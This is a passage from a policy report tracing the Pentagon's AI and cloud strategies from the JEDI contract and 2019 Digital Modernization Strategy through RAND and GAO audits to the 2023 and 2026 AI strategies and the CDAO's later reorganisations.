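Deasy answered that the department already used many clouds from many vendors and would continue to, because one general-purpose cloud could never meet all its needs. A separate contract would supply office software, for instance. He also stressed that JEDI's ten years were divided into an initial term of two years and later terms of three. After each term, the department could stop, reconsider and bring in other companies. He thought this suited a technology that changed substantially every two or three years.

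Deasy's most practical argument for starting with one cloud company was the workload. Each new company would have to pass security certification and penetration tests, set up separate systems for unclassified, secret and top secret work, and teach the department's staff to use its tools. Deasy said that doing this with three or four companies at once would take years, and he wanted to learn how to do it with one first. He also had users waiting, including Transportation Command, which planned to build its next generation of applications on JEDI.

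This is a good case for starting with one vendor but a weaker one for a contract that could last ten years, because every application built on that vendor's tools would make it harder to switch at the next break in the contract. Shanahan's complaint that troops could not easily move data from "cloud A" to "cloud B" is at least as good an argument for common data standards as for a single supplier. The department would need those standards anyway if it kept several clouds.

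Deasy's commitment to adding vendors was also rather loose. In October, the senators reminded him that he had spoken of further awards within a few years at most, and asked for a timeline. Deasy replied that the department would look at the "feasibility and utility" of another contract for unclassified work, but gave no date. By then Esper had recused himself from choosing the vendor and left that to his deputy. Vergun (2019) reports in *DoD's CIO Explains Advancements in Digital Modernization* that the department started building JEDI on 12 December and that the JAIC was among its 14 early adopters.

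### New powers over budgets and standards

The plan also described new CIO powers, which Congress had granted in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 and which took effect on 1 January 2019. The same law made the CIO's job subject to Senate confirmation, so Deasy had to be nominated for a post he had held for more than a year. The White House announced the nomination while he was talking to the Defense Writers Group, and a reporter told him about it.

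Under the CIO's budget power, the services and defense agencies send him their proposed information technology budgets before these go to the department's comptroller. By 31 January he must tell the defense secretary whether he certifies each one as adequate. By 31 March the secretary must report any inadequate budgets to Congress and explain what he intends to do about them. The CIO can't move money himself, but he can embarrass a service in front of Congress, which funds it. Deasy described withholding certification as one of his most effective tools.

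The CIO's power over standards is stronger on paper. The services and agencies may not develop or buy information technology that does not fully comply with standards the CIO sets, whereas the JAIC's rule for large AI projects required only coordination. If Deasy had set a standard for labelling maintenance data, the services would have had to follow it in any new system they bought.

In June 2019, Deasy told reporters that he had never had to "play the card" of his new authorities. He said the services' leaders already agreed that they needed common data, a shared cloud and a common approach to AI. They may have agreed on these aims, but agreement is easier before anyone has to give up a system, and the largest shared system did not yet exist.

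In October he told senators that he had used the budget power for the first time on the fiscal 2020 budget. This is consistent with his June remark, which was about overruling the services on technical choices, and in any case he had certified the budget as adequate. He said the review helped steer money to his priorities, including $268 million more for the JAIC and $242 million more for cybersecurity. It is hard to know how much of that was due to his review, since AI was already a priority for the department's leaders and he was making the case for his confirmation.

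The department also wrote that it would move away from an "opt-in" approach, in which each service decided whether to use shared systems. The plan says that all parts of the department will be "required to adopt" the new office software, including email and word processing, but it has no such requirement for JEDI or the JAIC's common foundation. The department still relied on persuasion to get the services to use shared systems for AI. When a reporter asked whether a memo would order the services to use JEDI, Deasy answered that the services were starting to see the value of common platforms.

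### Familiar themes

The trade press was not very enthusiastic. MeriTalk wrote that the main points covered "already-familiar territory". FedScoop's *DOD unveils digital modernization strategy with familiar themes for upgrading IT* was harsher and noted that many of the department's earlier modernisation efforts had failed, "with an archive of inspector general reports to prove it". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that much of the plan mirrored work the Air Force was already doing.

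Much of the strategy predated July 2019. Deasy had been giving speeches about the same four priorities for a year. The sentence that sets out his vision, about a more secure and "seamless" architecture, quotes a department document from August 2016, almost two years before he arrived. Most of the projects belonged to the Joint Information Environment, an existing programme to connect and standardise the department's networks.

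The main change was the CIO's authority over budgets, which MeriTalk and FedScoop both described. Congress had created that authority, but the strategy gave the CIO a standard to apply. Deasy told the Defense Writers Group that the document was "the basis of our review" of the services' budgets. A service that neglected the shared cloud or the cybersecurity standards could now, at least in principle, fail that review. Failing a service for being late would be harder because the plan had set no dates.

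## What audits found and what replaced the two strategies

The missing dates in the Digital Modernization Strategy were typical of the department's planning for AI. In December 2019, RAND published the study that the JAIC had requested a year earlier. The study found much the same gap in the AI Strategy.

### RAND's study of 2019

The researchers examined how well the department could build or buy AI, test it, deploy it and maintain it at scale. They held 59 interviews in the Department of Defense, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the department's AI investments in an annex that is not public. They judged the department on organisation, research and testing, adoption, innovation, data and talent, and found it "significantly challenged" on all six.

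The AI Strategy had no baselines or metrics to show whether it was working. It was supposed to speed up the use of AI, for example, but nobody could measure that without knowing how much AI the services used at the start. RAND also concluded that the department had not given the JAIC the visibility, authority or resources it needed, which made its job "exceedingly difficult".

The JAIC sponsored the study, so it had an interest in that second conclusion, and more than half of the interviews were with people in the department. But the conclusion fits what Deasy had told Congress about the JAIC's limited powers, and the rest of the study did not flatter the JAIC. The complaint about resources was the first to become outdated, because the JAIC's budget rose from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $242.5 million the next year.

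The most serious finding was that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it would perform well and safely, especially in systems where a failure could be dangerous. RAND noted that everyone using AI had this problem, and recommended that every AI project the department funded include money for testing.

*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a later summary of the study, also gives its estimates of how long large-scale use would take. These were up to five years for administrative uses, five to ten for most support to missions, such as Maven's video analysis, and more than ten for most AI in weapon systems. The five-to-ten-year estimate has proved fairly accurate for Maven. In 2026 the department's leaders ordered that the Maven Smart System, a command platform built by Palantir, become a formal long-term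 programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Some later changes went in the direction RAND had recommended. Deasy's office issued an AI governance plan in May 2020, and Congress soon raised the JAIC's standing, though it is unclear how much the study influenced either.

### The ethical principles of 2020

On 24 February 2020 Deasy and Jack Shanahan presented five ethical principles for AI at the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed Deasy to adopt them on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) reported that the board had spent 15 months consulting experts and the public. The principles fulfilled the AI Strategy's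 first promise on safety.

The five principles were:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what AI systems do.
- **Equitable:** the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
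- **Governable:** people can "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principles were broader than Directive 3000.09, which applied only to weapons. The last principle also came closer to requiring an off switch than anything in the strategy's public summary. But like the directive, the principles were vague. They did not define "appropriate" or specify how reliable a system had to be before a commander could use it. The Department of Defense made the JAIC the focal point for putting the principles into practice, two months after RAND found that the JAIC lacked the authority for its existing job.

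### GAO's grades

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published the fullest audit of the AI Strategy, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2022. GAO checked the strategy for ten characteristics that it expects in a comprehensive plan. The strategy fully included four and partly included six.

| Characteristic | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | The main purpose is clear |
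| Goals and objectives | Full | There are overall goals and desired results |
| Ethical values | Full | Leadership in ethics and safety is a line of work |
| Workforce | Full | The workforce is a line of work |
| Problem, scope and method | Partial | No account of how officials developed the strategy |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Partial | Milestones and measures for only some activities |
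| Resources and investments | Partial | No list of the kinds of resources needed |
| Roles and coordination | Partial | No explanation of the JAIC's role in carrying out the strategy |
| Outside factors | Partial | Rivals' progress, but not technical obstacles |
| Risk | Partial | A list of risks, but no plan for reducing them |

GAO assessed the classified AI strategy and its public summary as one document, so the department could not answer that the missing details were classified. A JAIC official told GAO that one gap existed because nobody had settled the resources when the strategy came out.

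The strategy earned full marks on ethics and the workforce by making each a line of work, but the marks are little evidence that the department did that work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that December, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people with those skills it would need.

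Counting AI projects also remained difficult. In April 2021 the JAIC gave Congress an inventory of 685 budget accounts that included some AI, but the inventory left out classified work and the JAIC could not total the spending. The 39 organisations that GAO surveyed had no consistent definition of AI. The survey also suggested that the JAIC's reach was uneven, since respondents described 49% of their working relationships with it as involving only "little" or "some" collaboration.

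The audit also covered the Digital Modernization Strategy, but only as one of nine other AI-related plans. It did not test whether Deasy's programme for cloud computing, communications and cybersecurity had worked. None of the nine plans fully described its risks or the resources it needed. An official in the CIO's office told GAO that many of the initiatives in the Digital Modernization Strategy had been at an early stage when staff drafted it, and that other bodies, led by the CIO's senior staff, may have dealt with resources and progress. That is a fair account of how a large department works, but outsiders had no single document against which to check the plan.

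GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. It asked for:

1. guidance so that future AI strategies would have all ten characteristics
2. a schedule for reviewing those strategies
3. a complete plan for the AI inventory
4. performance measures for AI work
5. a roadmap for the shared development platform
6. common terminology
7. a clear division of responsibilities among the organisations working together on AI

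GAO has closed the first six recommendations as implemented, according to the recommendations page for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The seventh, still open, concerns who had authority over whom, which Patrick Shanahan's 2018 memo had left unsettled.

### The end of JEDI, the JAIC and the shared platform

In October 2019 the department awarded JEDI to Microsoft. Amazon challenged the decision in court, and on 6 July 2021 the department cancelled the contract. It said its requirements had changed, it knew more about cloud computing, and the industry had advanced. In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. More than three years earlier, Deasy had defended starting with one vendor against critics who wanted several from the start.

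The shared platform for building AI depended less on JEDI than its supporters had suggested. The JAIC began work on the platform, the Joint Common Foundation, in 2019 as the main piece of the common foundation that the AI Strategy had promised. It opened on Amazon's cloud in March 2021 and on Microsoft's in May, while JEDI was still being litigated. Anyone with a department identity card could join and start building.

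But the first version handled only unclassified work. JAIC officials wanted to add classified data by 2023. They told GAO that the pandemic and contract and budget problems, including JEDI's cancellation, had delayed the full version. They had planned to finish a roadmap by August 2021 but still did not have one that November. AI work could start without an enterprise cloud, so Jack Shanahan's claim that one was "existential" for AI was too strong, but it had some truth for larger-scale work.

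By January 2023 the department had merged the main parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana, a data analysis system that began in the comptroller's office. In September 2025 it confirmed to GAO that it no longer supported the Joint Common Foundation and had developed alternatives, which users across the department had adopted. GAO then closed its recommendation for a roadmap as implemented, because the department had produced one and the alternatives were meant to meet the same needs. A January 2026 memo ordered that Advana be restructured around a new "War Data Platform", according to *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026).

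The JAIC left the CIO's control before it ceased to exist. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 made its director report directly to the deputy secretary and allowed the center to award up to $75 million in new contracts through fiscal 2025. Deasy left the department at about the same time, in January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration.

The JAIC had started by building AI systems itself, but by 2021 it was mostly giving other organisations technical help, advice and support with purchasing. On 8 December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered the creation of a chief digital and AI officer. The new office, the CDAO, began operating on 1 February 2022. It combined the JAIC with Advana's managers, the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The department formally closed the JAIC later that year.

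This reorganisation put AI and data together, which made sense given how often poor data had held up the JAIC's projects. It also separated AI from cloud computing, communications and cybersecurity, which stayed with the CIO, so one official no longer oversaw all four of Deasy's priorities. The Digital Modernization Strategy covered the years to fiscal 2023, and in June 2024 the CIO's office published a new information technology plan called Fulcrum.

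### The AI strategies of 2023 and 2026

On 2 November 2023 the department replaced the 2018 AI Strategy and a separate 2020 data strategy with its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which it said "builds upon and supersedes" them. It drew its needs as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom, analysis in the middle and "Responsible AI", meaning the development and use of AI in line with the five ethical principles, at the top.

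The new strategy also fell behind schedule. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2024), in an evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy, found that the plan for carrying out the strategy was still a draft in June 2024. The CDAO's charter was still a draft too, two years after it was due. Officials in both the CDAO and the CIO's office said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role. The department had approved the plan by the time the inspector general published the evaluation that November, and it issued the charter the same month.

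Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by then titled secretary of war, signed a very different strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memos issued that day, which he followed with a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the six-page strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

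All three strategies called for speed, but their goals and deadlines differed. In 2018 the department wanted to adopt AI faster but set few milestones. In 2023 it wanted to release software in "hours or days, not months or years", and gave each service and agency 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and set much tighter deadlines. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" had six months to show first results, and the armed forces were to get suppliers' newest AI models within 30 days of public release. A board that met monthly could waive any requirement not set by law.

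The department's choice of projects had also changed considerably. The JAIC's first projects dealt with helicopter maintenance and wildfires. Hegseth's seven projects included Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technologists would try out new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, which would develop AI agents to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American AI models.

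Hegseth supplied some of what RAND and GAO had found missing in 2018 by requiring a single leader and monthly progress reports for each project. He ordered that AI projects be judged by speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on the mission. Measuring the effect on the mission might reveal a system that fails badly, but none of the three measures directly counts errors or accidents.

The change on safety was sharper. The 2018 strategy promised research on reliable systems and better testing. The 2023 strategy accepted that the department could not foresee every risk, and proposed to manage risk by releasing systems in small steps, with testers and users reporting problems. That approach works well when mistakes are easy to reverse, as in office software, and less well in combat. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did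 not define alignment or give evidence for the comparison, and he said officials should eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification.

The first two strategies both treated ethical conduct as an American strength that would help the department adopt AI. Hegseth kept the term "Responsible AI" but redefined it under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He said models should be free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. He did not mention the five principles of 2020, though he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo.

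The contract language, like the Google protest of 2018, raises the question of whether a technology company can refuse some military uses of its work. The department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and in October 2026 it asked a full federal appeals court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) noted.

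The strategies also differ in how they describe rivals. The 2018 strategy singled out China and Russia and warned that their investments threatened American advantages. In 2023 the Department of Defense named China and referred to "other strategic competitors". Hegseth named no country, though he wrote of an "AI arms race". He also wrote that the United States already had a lead in military AI, established during President Trump's first term, the period of Deasy's two strategies. He offered no comparison with other countries to support this. RAND's 2019 findings make the claim harder to believe but don't strictly contradict it, because Tarraf and colleagues deliberately avoided comparing the department with other countries, and a badly prepared force can still be ahead of its rivals.

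### The position in late 2026

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO had previously reported to the deputy secretary. The move gave the research office the kind of central AI organisation it had expected to run in 2018.

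The move also affected the staff who were supposed to put the ethical principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of 14 October 2026 examined Responsible AI across the department. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring.

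A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with, Bot Mutiny reported.

Some services and agencies had done better. Nine of the ten that the auditors surveyed had set up AI oversight bodies or taken steps towards them. The survey covered only one AI project in each, so it can't show how well oversight works across the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. But according to Bot Mutiny, earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and the auditors suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry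 them out.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and in November the CDAO changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean that the department has built AI more capable than people. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

It has become harder to tell who is responsible for them. Vincent found that by late November the office's website listed only Stanley and a deputy. An anonymous source said the director of the Maven Smart System had left that post and several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.
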